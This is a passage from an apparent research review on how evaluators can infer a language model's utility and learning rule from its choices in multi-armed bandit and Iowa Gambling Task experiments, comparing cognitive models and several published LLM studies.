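These arms can distinguish an agent that follows expected value from one that follows frequency, but they do not show why an agent follows frequency. Suppose an agent knows the payoffs perfectly and has square-root utility, so a gain of *x* points is worth √*x* and a loss of *x* points −√*x*. Arm 1 is worth 0.9 × √3 − 0.1 × √17 = 1.15. Arms 2, 3 and 4 are worth 0.46, −0.46 and −1.15. This agent ranks arm 2 above arm 3, as the counting agent does.

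Other exponents can produce the same preference as the square root. With utility *x*^*a*, arm 2 is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 19^*a* and arm 3 is worth the negative of that, so the agent prefers arm 2 whenever 19^*a* is less than 9, which means *a* is below about 0.75.

A short memory leads to the same choice. Suppose an agent values every point equally, sees both payoffs in every round, and remembers only each arm's latest outcome. It chooses arm 2 unless arm 2 has just lost 19 points or arm 3 has just won 19. It therefore chooses arm 2 in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of rounds.

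To tell these agents apart, the evaluator has to offer the same payoffs again in a form that requires no learning, for example by stating the odds or showing each arm's average payoff so far. The table shows which of arms 2 and 3 each agent would choose.

| Agent | Learns from outcomes | Reads each arm's average | Reads the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values points equally, remembers everything | Arm 3 | Arm 3 | Arm 3 |
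| Values points equally, remembers the latest outcome | Arm 2, in 81% of rounds | Arm 3 | Arm 3 |
| Square-root utility, remembers everything | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 2 |

In the middle column, an agent with square-root utility that reads "average −1" and "average +1" may treat these averages as the payoffs and take arm 3. Its choice then doesn't reveal its taste for frequent small gains, because an average hides the individual outcomes to which its utility applies. An evaluator who compared only the first two columns would wrongly conclude that the agent had been forgetful. A running tally, such as "+1 point 65 times, −19 points 7 times", avoids this error because it shows the individual outcomes without requiring the agent to remember them.

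Even if the written odds reveal the agent's utility, the repeated game is useful because it shows what the agent does when it has to learn. The difference between the two versions measures what learning contributes. Written odds can also distort choices in their own way. GPT-4.1's apparent concern for losses, for example, depended on whether it read odds or lists. Agreement between the two versions is therefore better evidence than either version's results alone.

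### Splitting the choices into outcome and frequency

Redesigning the task cannot change data already collected, so analysts have tried to separate the influences by calculation. In an example for one player, Horstmann, Villringer and Neumann (2013), in *Corrigendum*, a correction to their 2012 paper on the Iowa task, describe each deck by three standardised numbers: its long-term outcome, how often it gives a gain, and how rarely it gives a loss. They then look for three weights that turn these numbers into the share of cards the player took from each deck.

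| Deck | Long-term outcome | Gain frequency | Loss frequency (higher = fewer losses) | Share of cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.86 | −0.86 | −1.47 | 15% |
| B | −0.86 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 50% |
| C | 0.86 | −0.86 | 0.79 | 10% |
| D | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 25% |
| Weight | −0.145 | 0.110 | 0.089 | |

Deck C has the best figure for losses, which fits a count of net losses over the first ten cards, where each of its five penalties only cancels the gain on the same card. The share for deck B is the 25% that random choice would give plus the weighted numbers: 0.25 + 0.145 × 0.86 + 0.110 × 0.86 + 0.089 × 0.34 = 0.50. The weights suggest that this player liked frequent gains and rare losses and chose against long-term outcome.

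This calculation is more informative than the net score. The artificial player that counted losses in the Iowa task took 0, 38, 24 and 38 cards from the four decks and earned a net score of +24. The calculation gives it a weight of exactly zero on long-term outcome and about 0.11 on each frequency, which describes the player correctly.

For a single player, however, the method can reproduce any set of shares exactly, because four shares that add up to 100% leave three free numbers and the method has three weights. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the player cared about these three features. The weights also add no information to the shares. The forgetful player and the gain-weighted player of decks B and D had identical shares, so both would get a weight of about −0.24 on long-term outcome, although the forgetful one valued every dollar equally.

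### Three models of learning

Models that follow the game card by card can use the order of the choices. Each of the three models below keeps a running value *V* for every deck and turns these values into choices with the same exponential formula as the model that Yechiam and colleagues used. The parameter θ again sets how consistent the choices are.

The prospect valence learning model borrows its utility function from prospect theory, a well-known account of choice under risk. A net gain of *x* is worth *x*^*a*, and a net loss of *x* is worth −λ*x*^*a*, where λ is the relative weight of losses. The model comes in two versions with different learning rules for this utility *u*:

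- Delta rule: new *V* = old *V* + φ × (*u* − old *V*), for the chosen deck only.
- Decay rule: new *V* = *d* × old *V* for every deck, plus *u* for the chosen deck.

Here φ and *d* lie between 0 and 1. The delta rule moves a deck's value towards an average of its past outcomes, while the decay rule keeps a fading sum of them, which also depends on how often the player has recently chosen the deck. *Revealing Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making With the hBayesDM Package* describes software that fits both versions to Iowa data, so the analyst chooses the rule.

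The choice between the delta and decay rules can change the inferred utility. Worthy and colleagues fitted both versions to the same players. With the delta rule, the average λ was 1.12, which would mean that people minded losses about as much as they liked gains. With the decay rule, it was 2.56. The average exponent was similar under both rules, at 0.48 and 0.43 respectively. The estimates of λ varied widely between individuals, so neither average is precise, but whether these people appear averse to losses depends on what the analyst assumes about their memory.

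The outcome-representation learning model, which Nedaei Janbesaraei and colleagues set out in full, keeps a separate account of frequency. For a net payoff *x* from the chosen deck, it makes two updates:

new *EV* = old *EV* + φ × (*x* − old *EV*)

new *EF* = old *EF* + φ × (sgn(*x*) − old *EF*)

*EV* tracks the amounts, in plain dollars. *EF* tracks how often the deck wins, because sgn(*x*) is +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 for a standoff. The learning rate φ has one value after gains and standoffs and another after losses. For the three decks that the player did not choose, *EF* moves towards −sgn(*x*)/3, as if a win here made a win elsewhere less likely. A third quantity, *PS*, tracks perseverance: it becomes 1/(1 + *K*) for the chosen deck, while the model divides it by 1 + *K* for the others. The deck's value is then

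*V* = *EV* + β₁ × *EF* + β₂ × *PS*

A positive β₁ means a preference for decks that win often, and a positive β₂ means a tendency to stay with the same deck. The model fixes θ at 1.

Ligneul (2019), in *Sequential exploration in the Iowa gambling task*, built the value plus sequential exploration model around a habit that other models had ignored. In data from 504 people, players took one card from each of the four decks within a block of four draws 11.1% of the time. When Ligneul shuffled the order of each person's choices, the figure was 6.0%. The model therefore splits a deck's value into two parts. The part for exploitation resembles the decay rule, with the exponent applied separately to the reward and the penalty on a card:

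chosen deck: new *exploit* = *d* × old *exploit* + reward^*a* − penalty^*a*

other decks: new *exploit* = *d* × old *exploit*

The part for exploration ignores money altogether:

chosen deck: new *explore* = 0

other decks: new *explore* = old *explore* + φ × (*b* − old *explore*)

The bonus *b* is positive for a player who prefers decks they haven't chosen recently, and negative for one who prefers familiar decks. An agent driven only by a positive bonus would cycle through the four decks and take 25 cards from each. Its net score would be zero, which would look like indifference even though it chose in a strict order.

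### The same choice in different models

These models place sensitivity to frequency in different parts of the agent. Suppose an agent has learned the payoffs of arms 2 and 3 well and chooses arm 2. In the prospect valence model with equal weight on gains and losses, this choice implies an exponent below 0.75, so the cause is utility. In the outcome-representation model with equal learning rates, and without perseverance or the adjustment for unchosen arms, arm 2 has *EV* = −1 and *EF* = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and arm 3 has the opposite values. The agent prefers arm 2 if −1 + 0.8β₁ is greater than 1 − 0.8β₁, which requires β₁ to be above 1.25. The cause is then a tally of wins, which the agent keeps separately from an undistorted record of the amounts.

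An evaluator can decide between these two models with a further experiment that multiplies every payoff by ten. Under a power function, the value of every arm grows by the same factor, so an agent with an exponent below 0.75 still prefers arm 2. An agent with a β₁ of 2 switches to arm 3, because the amounts have grown tenfold but the number of wins has not changed. The evaluator therefore needs the models in order to choose payoffs that would tell them apart.

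Some differences between the models are closer to a matter of labelling. In the outcome-representation model, a player can learn half as fast from losses as from gains. Such a player's estimate for deck B settles on average at (0.9 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,150)/0.95, or about +$34 a card. A player who learns evenly but gives losses 49% of their proper weight has the same average estimate. The first description attributes the estimate to learning and the second to utility, but the two players' choices may hardly differ. Written odds would help separate the two explanations, because the player would not have to learn the odds and the learning rate would have no effect.

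### Testing the models on simulated players

Before trusting such estimates, analysts can test the method through parameter recovery. They simulate players with known parameters, fit the model to the simulated choices, and compare the estimates with the true values. In a related check, model recovery, they test whether the fitting procedure can identify which model produced the data.

Ligneul simulated 504 players from each of six models. The procedure identified three well: his own, the model that Yechiam and colleagues used, and the prospect valence model with the decay rule. It did worst with the delta version of the prospect valence model and the perseveration model that Worthy and colleagues proposed, and the outcome-representation model came in between. Ligneul also reports that parameter recovery favoured his model. According to Nedaei Janbesaraei and colleagues, the developers of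 the outcome-representation model had earlier found its parameters easier to recover than those of the delta version.

Some parameters can be recovered much better than others within a single study. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, which used reward tasks other than the Iowa Gambling Task, found excellent recovery for most parameters, with correlations above 0.75 between true and estimated values. The lowest correlation was 0.46, for sensitivity to reward in one of the models, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between players. This weakness matters for inferring utility because sensitivity to reward is closer to utility than a learning rate is.

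The Iowa models can run into similar trouble because changes in the exponent and in the consistency of choice can partly offset each other. Raising the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the worth of $100 from 10 to about 16, but lowering θ, which sets the consistency, can undo much of the effect on the choice probabilities. A hundred cards may therefore not be enough to estimate the two separately.

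Good recovery also doesn't show whether real players resemble the simulated ones. Ligneul's model, the best of his six, correctly predicted 59.2% of people's choices when he fitted it to their data, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted 1,993 runs of four different decks, but the players produced 5,247. Nedaei Janbesaraei and colleagues simulated a hundred-card game for each of 60⁵ combinations of parameters, or about 778 million per model, to see which patterns of choice each model can produce. They also describe earlier work in which the model that Yechiam and colleagues used rarely produced a preference for decks with infrequent losses. Analysts who fit that model to someone who prefers such decks will still get parameter values, but those values will misrepresent the preference.

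Another check is whether a player's parameters stay the same in a new task. If an exponent changes with the payoff table, it reflects the game as much as the player. Dai, Kerestes and colleagues (2015), in *An improved cognitive model of the Iowa and Soochow Gambling Tasks*, tried to build a model whose estimates agree better across those two tasks than earlier models' did.

### Inferring rewards from exploration

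Computer scientists have asked more generally what an observer can learn from a learner's choices. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* defines the inverse bandit problem, in which an observer must infer the arms' rewards from seeing only which arms an agent pulls. The usual approach assumes that the agent already knows these rewards and chooses the best arm most of the time. The paper proves that inference based on this assumption can fail permanently when the agent is still learning.

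In a simple case, one arm always pays 0.5, and another pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. A greedy agent tries the uncertain arm once and from then on takes whichever arm has the higher average. In 30% of games the first try pays nothing, and the agent never returns to the better arm. An observer who assumes that the agent knows the payoffs concludes that the fixed arm is better, and grows more confident with every round. In the paper's version, a robot that helps by pulling the arm the agent has chosen most often can keep both of them on the worse arm permanently.

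A worse learner can reveal more about its rewards. An agent that follows win-stay, lose-shift in a game with only two rewards, 0 and 1, never stops pulling bad arms. But an observer who knows the rule can work out every reward from the next choice, since the agent stays after a 1 and moves after a 0. The paper proves that a robot with this knowledge can guide the agent to the best achievable result. In the Iowa task, the same rule would reveal much less. Staying would show that the last card won but not how much, so the observer would learn only how often each deck wins, and the Iowa confound would remain.

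Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, show how to recover amounts as well. An agent that always pulls the best arm reveals only that the other arms are worse. An agent that is still exploring reveals how much worse, because the time at which it gives up on an arm depends on the gap. Their method for the UCB algorithm works as follows. In a game of *T* rounds, the agent scores each arm by its average so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln *T*/*n*), where *n* is the number of times it has pulled that arm, and it pulls the arm with the highest score. When it switches from a worse arm to the best one for the last time, the two scores must be almost equal:

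average of the best arm + its bonus ≈ average of the worse arm + its bonus

The gap between the averages is therefore about equal to the difference between the bonuses, which the observer can calculate from the number of pulls. Suppose that in a game of 1,000 rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1, the agent had by then pulled the best arm 900 times and the worse one 80 times. The bonuses are 0.124 and 0.416, so the best arm's average reward is about 0.29 higher.

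The method is useful for evaluating an AI agent because the evaluator knows the points. If the agent runs UCB on its own utilities, the method recovers the gap in utility between two arms, which the evaluator can compare with the gap in points. For arms 2 and 3, the method would show arm 3 ahead by 2 if the agent values every point equally, but arm 2 ahead by 0.93 if the agent has square-root utility.

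Guo and colleagues also prove that for any learning algorithm and any method of estimation, there are cases in which the average error is at least 1/(16√*n*), where *n* is the expected number of pulls of the arm in question (the bound is 1/16 when *n* is below one). Halving this minimum requires four times as many pulls. Agents that learn efficiently soon stop pulling bad arms, so they reveal less about them. In simulations with up to 20 arms, including some where the arms were ways of charging a battery that differ in how long the battery lasts, the estimates improved as the games grew longer.

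The method depends on knowing the algorithm. If the observer knows that the agent uses UCB but not how large its bonuses are, every estimated gap is wrong by the same factor, but the observer can still tell that one arm is twice as far behind the best as another. With some other algorithms, the choices contain no information about the size of the gaps. For example, an agent might pull arms at random for the first 100 of 1,000 rounds and then commit to the arm with the best average. Its choices show only which arm that was. Guo and colleagues also show that knowing how many times each arm was pulled, but not in what order, leaves an error that does not shrink as the game gets longer, even for algorithms that learn about as fast as possible.

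### Recovering what the agent believes

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, aim at a different target. They try to recover the agent's current estimate of each arm, right or wrong, and they do so for agents that choose with some randomness. In the family of algorithms they study, the probability of choosing arm *i* is

*qᵢ* = *v*((μᵢ − κ)/σᵢ)

where μᵢ is the agent's estimate of the arm, σᵢ is its uncertainty about that estimate, κ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one, and *v* is a rising curve such as the cumulative normal distribution. An observer who knows the probabilities can run the formula backwards. The threshold cancels when the observer compares two arms, and the uncertainties follow from the number of pulls, provided that the observer knows the agent's starting uncertainty and the noise in the rewards. In this ideal case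 the recovery is exact. The paper also limits the error when the observer has only estimates of the probabilities, or when the agent only roughly follows the formula, and simulations support the analysis.

The formula stops being useful once the agent has settled on one arm. For example, if two arms each have an uncertainty of one point and the agent chooses them 70% and 30% of the time, its estimates differ by 1.05 points. An error of 0.9 percentage points in the probability changes that difference by about 0.05. If the agent chooses them 99% and 1% of the time, the difference is 4.65 points, and the same error can raise it to 6.18. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the agent might still have chosen either arm.

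Rerunning a language model from the same history directly estimates its choice probabilities, but this fails when the model is nearly certain. If it chooses one arm 99.99% of the time, a thousand reruns will usually include no other choice, so they can't put an upper limit on the difference in utility between the arms.

Recovered beliefs could also help show whether an agent keeps choosing arm 2 because of its memory or its utility. If its estimate of arm 2 drops sharply after each 19-point loss and returns to its old level two rounds later, the agent is forgetting. If the estimate stays steady and positive through many losses, its utility is a more likely cause. But the uncertainties in the formula assume an agent that keeps all its evidence, so the recovered estimates would be only a rough guide for a forgetful agent.

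### When the model of the agent is wrong

All these methods depend on an assumption about how the agent learns and chooses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what happens when that assumption is false. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Most methods assume that the agent behaves optimally, or does so with a simple kind of noise. For each standard assumption, Skalse and Abate work out exactly which reward functions fit the same behaviour, and how far the real behaviour can depart from the assumption before the inferred reward becomes faulty. They consider it unrealistic to hope for an error-free model of human behaviour, so in practice it matters which errors the inference can tolerate.

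In Horowitz and Plonsky's Task 1, the agent with linear utility and a memory of three outcomes takes the risky option 73% of the time. An analyst who assumes that the agent knows the odds and chooses with the usual noise would estimate the risky option's advantage as ln(0.73/0.27)/θ, which is about 1 point if θ is 1 and about half a point if θ is 2. The risky option is in fact worse by 0.1 points. Assuming that the agent knows the odds does far more harm than choosing the wrong θ, because it gives the estimate the wrong sign, and changing θ can only change the estimate's size.

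Skalse and Abate cite earlier studies with similar lessons. Chan and colleagues (2021) confirmed that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that better models reduce these errors. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that a wrong assumption about which options the agent was choosing among can be catastrophic. An analyst makes a similar mistake by treating an arm the agent has never tried as one it considered and rejected.

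### Testing the learning rule separately

The remedy works only if the evaluator knows the agent's learning rule or can test it without relying on the utility in question. The rule is known for a standard algorithm such as UCB, but the evaluator has to discover it for a language model. A game with only two payoffs is a good place to start. If every arm pays either +1 or −1, any agent that prefers winning and averages the outcomes it remembers will rank the arms by their share of remembered wins, whatever the shape of its utility function. How the agent responds to old and new outcomes in this game is therefore evidence about its memory.

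The evaluator can then apply what the simple game showed about the agent's memory to the game with arms 2 and 3. If the agent used only the latest outcome in the simple game, it would be expected to choose arm 2 in 81% of rounds even if it valued all points equally, so the evaluator need not assume a curved utility. If the agent used its whole record, the same 81% suggests either a curved utility or a separate tally of wins, and multiplying the payoffs by ten can help distinguish them.

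The evaluator can test for recency more directly by editing the record to make two histories. Both contain the same outcomes, but arm 2's 19-point loss comes at the start of one and at the end of the other. An agent that weighs all its evidence equally makes the same choice after both, whatever its utility. If the agent prefers arm 2 only when the loss is old, it is giving more weight to recent outcomes. The instructions must state that the odds never change, because otherwise an agent could sensibly do this.

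An agent that consults a few random memories, as Erev and colleagues suggest people do, would pass this test and still neglect rare losses. Changing the size of the loss can reveal this neglect. If arm 2's rare loss grows from 19 points to 400, an agent with square-root utility values the arm at 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 and moves to arm 3. An agent that draws three memories from each arm chooses arm 2 whenever none of the six memories is of a rare outcome, which happens 53% of the time, however large the loss is.

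A learning rule that holds in one format may not hold in another. In Task 2, GPT-4o mini followed win-stay, lose-shift closely when the earlier rounds were messages in a chat, but not when the prompt listed them. A learning model fitted to the chat choices would have given the wrong utility when applied to the list choices. The learning rule therefore has to be tested with the same format, the same kind of names and a game of similar length as the evaluation it is meant to support.

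Even then, an agent that stops exploring after a few rounds leaves too little evidence for any of these methods. The evaluator can force it to try every arm or supply a history, as Schmied and colleagues did with Gemma2. Its later choices show how it uses evidence it would not have gathered itself. The evaluator can estimate a utility from those choices, but cannot use them to predict what the agent will do when it has to gather the evidence itself.

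## Whether language models respond to how often or how much they lose

At least three research groups have given language models the Iowa task itself. The models often earned more than people did, but how many cards they took from each deck is more informative than their total earnings, as with people.

### The same score from opposite decks

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 play 80 rounds of a version of the task with treasure chests in place of decks. Each model read a list of its past rewards and penalties before each choice, then gave its choice and a reason for it. All five models had higher net scores than the 120 people who played the same game.

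The altered payoffs kept the structure of the original task. Decks A and C had five small penalties in every ten cards, B and D had one large penalty in ten, and C and D had equal expected values. Comparing B with D shows whether a player responds to expected value when penalties are equally rare, and comparing C with D shows which pattern of penalties it prefers when expected value is equal. The net score adds C and D together, so it can't show a preference between them.

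The table shows the choices in the last ten rounds, with net scores calculated from the same figures.

| Player | Deck C | Deck D | Decks A and B together | Net score (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32% | 29% | 38% | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 44% | 29% | +0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 88% | 3% | +0.94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 57% | 4% | +0.93 |
| o4-mini | 80% | 15% | 4% | +0.91 |
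| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 39% | 3% | +0.95 |

Claude and DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same net score, but Claude took nearly all its cards from deck D and DeepSeek-R1 took most of its cards from deck C.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models are more sensitive than people to how often penalties come. The spread of penalties did affect the models' choices, but if they had simply avoided frequent penalties, all five would have preferred D. Two of them preferred C, which has five times as many penalties. The amounts also clearly influenced every model, because a player that only counted penalties would choose B as often as D. Claude took 88% of its cards from D and at most 3% from B. GPT-4o, the weakest of the five, took 44% from D and at most 29% from B.

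People's even split between C and D is also ambiguous. They may not have cared how often the penalties came, or half of them may have disliked frequent penalties and settled on D while the other half disliked large ones and settled on C.

### Other reasons to prefer C or D

An agent that maximises expected value has no reason to prefer either of decks C and D. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that reasoning models maximise expected gains by default, so a very small bias can decide which of the two decks such a model chooses.

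An agent that prefers steady payoffs would favour deck C. With the original Iowa amounts, the standard deviation of a card is $25 in deck C and $75 in deck D. This preference could explain the choices of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but not those of the other three models. It is also hard to distinguish from a response to frequency. If two decks pay the same reward and have the same average, the one with rarer penalties must have larger ones, so an agent that likes rare penalties and an agent that doesn't mind large ones will both choose D.

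The models may also have counted losses differently. In the first ten cards of the original decks, C has five penalties and D has one. But if each penalty is subtracted from the reward on the same card, C has no net losses and D still has one. Two models with the same dislike of frequent losses could therefore choose opposite decks. The two that preferred C were the study's reasoning models, which may be more likely to do the subtraction. This is a guess, and it depends on how closely the altered payoffs resemble the original ones.

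Early luck can produce a strong preference even in an agent that values every dollar equally. Suppose the agent knows that deck C averages $25 a card, starts with deck D, and always takes the deck with the higher average so far. With the original payoffs, D pays $50 a card and has one $250 penalty in its first ten cards. If the penalty comes on card *n*, D's average falls to 50 − 250/*n*, which is below $25 for any *n* under ten, so the agent switches to C and never returns. If the penalty is equally likely to fall on any of the ten cards, the agent makes this switch in nine games out of ten.

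Such luck may not have averaged out across games. The supplement to Li and colleagues' study plots each deck's payoffs by the number of times the player has chosen it, which suggests that the cards came in the same order in every game. In that case, a late first penalty in D would have made D look good to every player that tried it. The order of cards can't by itself explain why the models differed, but its effect could have depended on how each model explored the decks and remembered the results.

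The order of the chests could have had a similar effect. Li and colleagues rotated the order so that no chest always came first, but C comes before D in three of the four orders they used (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC). An agent that tried the chests from left to right and stayed with the first good one would settle on C in 75% of games, close to o4-mini's 80%. Using every possible order, or a random one, would remove this problem.

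A tendency to stay with one deck turns any of these small influences into a large difference. When one planet paid better in Wang and colleagues' two-planet game, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 at their least random setting switched after 1% to 2% of failures, and GPT-4.1 after 10%. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BioLLMAgent*, simulated Iowa players with language models. Their figures imply that Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, put all its choices on one deck, and it still chose very unevenly when they told it to spread them evenly.

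Li and colleagues ran 19 versions of the game with GPT-4o, ten times each, varying the model's randomness, the story, the role it played and the size of the payoffs. GPT-4o leaned towards D every time, so a quirk of one prompt is unlikely to be the cause. But none of these versions changed how often the penalties came, and doubling the payoffs leaves C and D with equal averages, so even a slight preference could still determine which one the model chose. The checks also covered only GPT-4o, so they don't show whether the preference for C in o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 is equally stable.

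### What the fitted loss aversion measures

Li and colleagues also fitted the prospect valence learning model with the decay rule to the choices. The table gives the average estimates. "Memory" is the share of a deck's value that carries over from one round to the next.

| Player | Memory | Exponent | Loss weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
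| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| o4-mini | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.87 |

The exponents are evidence against the view that the models are more sensitive to frequency than people are. At an exponent of 0, only the number of gains and losses matters, and people's average of 0.32 is much closer to 0 than any model's. With the original Iowa payoffs, an agent with people's average exponent and loss weight would value deck B at 2.9 and deck D at 2.5, so it would prefer deck B, which loses money overall. An agent with GPT-4o's estimates would value them at 13 and 26, so it would prefer deck D. In this respect the fitted model contradicts the conclusion that Li and colleagues drew from the deck shares.

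They interpret the higher loss weights as a stronger reaction to penalties. Yet the two models with the highest loss weights preferred C, the good deck with the most penalties. This is possible because λ multiplies the size of a net loss. In the first ten cards of the original task, deck D has one net loss of $200 and deck C has none, so an agent with exponent *a* prefers C when

0.5 × 50^*a* > 0.9 × 50^*a* − 0.1λ × 200^*a*

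which simplifies to λ > 4^(1 − *a*). For o4-mini's exponent the threshold is 1.28, and its λ is 1.49. A high λ may thus be little more than another description of choosing C. Whether the choice came from a dislike of large losses, an early penalty in D or the order of the chests, the fitted model has to express it through the same few parameters.

The formula predicts that Claude should slightly prefer C, because its λ of 1.17 is just above its threshold of 1.09, but Claude chose D 88% of the time. The altered payoffs or the decay rule may explain this. If an agent keeps choosing a deck whose outcomes are worth *u* on average, the rule's fading sum for that deck grows towards *u*/(1 − memory), or about 17*u* with Claude's estimate. The sum for a deck it stops choosing fades towards zero. The rule can therefore account for Claude's repeated choice of D with a long memory, even if Claude kept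 choosing D for another reason.

Some of the reported differences in loss weight are also small, with Claude's and Gemini's averages less than 0.1 above the human average. These differences are statistically significant because the test compares ranks and the median person's loss weight, 0.59, was well below the human average. For GPT-4o and at least half of the people, λ is below 1, so "loss aversion" is a poor name for these estimates.

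A second game in the same study provides a check on DeepSeek-R1's estimated λ. A coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, and the player could see how many boxes there were of each of two colours. It then bet between 5% and 95% of its points on the colour of the box with the coin, winning the amount bet if it was right and losing it if it was wrong. An agent that gives losses 1.87 times the weight of equal gains should bet more than the minimum only if its chance of winning is above 1.87/2.87, or 65%, so it should bet the minimum when six boxes are one colour and four are the other. DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% of its points whatever the odds, so its high λ in the Iowa game does not describe a general dislike of losing.

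In another gambling task, *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that fitted loss aversion fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and that people's was close to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Li and colleagues also found no significant difference between people and GPT-4o. This agreement is some evidence that the estimate for GPT-4o is not specific to one game. But the Iowa results suggest that a falling estimate may not always mean a weaker dislike of losses.

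### Anonymous decks and excluded players

Zhang and colleagues used the clinical version of the task to compare 1,763 Chinese undergraduates with DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview. Each model played with an ordinary prompt and with one asking it to reason step by step, with 48 simulated participants in each of the six conditions.

The random three-letter deck names help prevent a model from recognizing the task, but they do not separate a deck's value from how often it loses. The clinical payoffs still come from the Iowa family of tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared the players mainly by their final gain, which has the same weakness as the net score because a player can earn a similar amount from deck C and from deck D.

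With ordinary prompts, GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview repeated choices without adapting to the results. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to follow the instructions and excluded both conditions, which removed 96 of the 288 simulated participants. This is reasonable in a study of how models learn the task, but the excluded games are among the most important for an evaluator who wants to infer utility. A model that keeps choosing the deck called "qzt" appears to have a strong preference, when it may only be repeating itself. With the step-by-step prompt, which presumably did not change its utility, GLM-Zero-Preview stayed in the analysis and finished with more money than the students did on average.

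DeepSeek-V3 also earned more than the students. Neither model differed significantly from the 48 students with the highest gains (the top 3%), whom Zhang and colleagues call experts. Because this group was defined by results, it would include lucky students as well as those who understood the decks.

Ligneul's value plus sequential exploration model fitted best. Its exponent is called "value sensitivity". A low exponent makes the size of rewards and penalties matter less, so sensitivity to frequency can appear as low value sensitivity. The language models had higher value sensitivity than the students overall and about the same as the experts. This agrees with the exponents that Li and colleagues found with different payoffs and a different learning model, which suggests that these language models respond more to amounts than ordinary players do.

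The two studies disagree about memory. According to Zhang and colleagues, people retained more of the past than the language models did. The estimates by Li and colleagues imply the opposite. Under those estimates, an outcome ten rounds old would keep about 3% (0.71^10) of its original weight for people and about 55% (0.94^10) for Claude. (Li and colleagues write that people weighed recent and past outcomes more evenly than the models did, but in their formula the lower value, 0.71, gives recent outcomes more weight.) The studies tested different language models and presented past results differently. Li and colleagues gave a complete list of results before every choice, while Zhang and colleagues used the conversation history and feedback on the previous choice. Estimates of memory may therefore not carry over from one setting to another, or they may depend on the learning model used to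 produce them.

### Small models and the losing deck B

*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows stronger signs of a prominent deck B in language models than either of these studies. It used the classic payoffs and four small open models: GPT-oss-20b, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Each model played as three kinds of agent. The first read a list of past results, the second wrote short reasoning between choices, and the third kept strategy notes, which it updated after each round.

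The experiment mainly tested whether emotion changes the model's choices. Before the game, the model imagined a scene that would evoke an emotion such as anger, without naming the emotion. Anger had no consistent effect. Of 48 comparisons between angry and neutral agents, two were statistically significant, about as many as expected by chance. The evidence against an effect is weaker for the agents that kept notes, because for them the experiment could reliably detect only shifts of at least three or four choices in twenty. In *Sparks of Rationality*, by contrast, models prompted into a state of mild fear never chose to gamble.

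The deck-level results, reported in an appendix, show that the agents favored the decks with infrequent losses. They chose D most often on average, but in some arrangements they often moved to B, which loses money overall. This resembles the human pattern and is the most direct evidence that frequent small gains can lead a language model to choose an option with lower expected value.

It is still weak evidence about utility. The detailed results come from the first 40 rounds, far too few to distinguish B from D reliably. The models also strongly preferred some of the letters A to D on their first choice, before they had any results. Ho and colleagues shuffled the decks to reduce this bias but found that the order still affected which decks the agents chose.

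The net scores are even less informative. The artificial player that counted losses in the Iowa task would score about +10 in 40 rounds, and no neutral agent had a higher average. In the second twenty rounds, GPT-oss-20b with notes scored +12, compared with about +5 for the artificial player, so it was not choosing in proportion to a count of wins and losses. But if the cards followed the classic order, a player could also have scored well for a while by avoiding any deck that had produced a net loss, because deck C has no net loss until its thirteenth card.

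In every game, Qwen2.5-7B with reasoning between choices had a net score of exactly zero in both blocks of twenty rounds and a profit of exactly zero. An agent that cycled through the four decks would get the same results, because with the classic payoffs, gains and losses across all four decks cancel after ten cards from each. The model's choices may therefore not have depended on the payoffs.

Profits don't solve the problem, because in a short game the points an agent earns can differ considerably from the expected value of its choices. Llama-3.1-8B with a list of past results had an average net score of −4, which implies a loss of about $100, but it made about $125. Although that one figure is very uncertain, if we exclude the agent that seems to have cycled, profits were higher than the net score implied in ten of the eleven neutral conditions. The order of the cards could explain this,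 since a player who leaves deck B before its first penalty has gained from a deck that loses money on average.

Ho and colleagues also fitted a choice model with separate parameters for sensitivity to a deck's average payoff and sensitivity to uncertainty. For GPT-oss-20b with notes, anger seemed to reduce sensitivity to average payoff between rounds 21 and 30. The model has no term for how often a deck wins, so it can't show whether the agents were following frequency. The outcome-representation learning model has such a term, and Zuo and colleagues found that it can be estimated well. In simulated players, the correlation between the true and estimated frequency weight was 0.87, compared with about 0.68 for the two learning rates. The simulations used parameters estimated from human data, so the method would need a separate check on players that behave like language models.

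### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published deck-by-deck results on the Iowa task for the strongest models of 2026. The closest evidence concerns the tendency to stick with earlier choices. Li and colleagues gave five models a card-sorting test, in which the player has to find a hidden rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Four of the models made more errors by continuing to use an old rule than by choosing at random, whereas people made more random errors.

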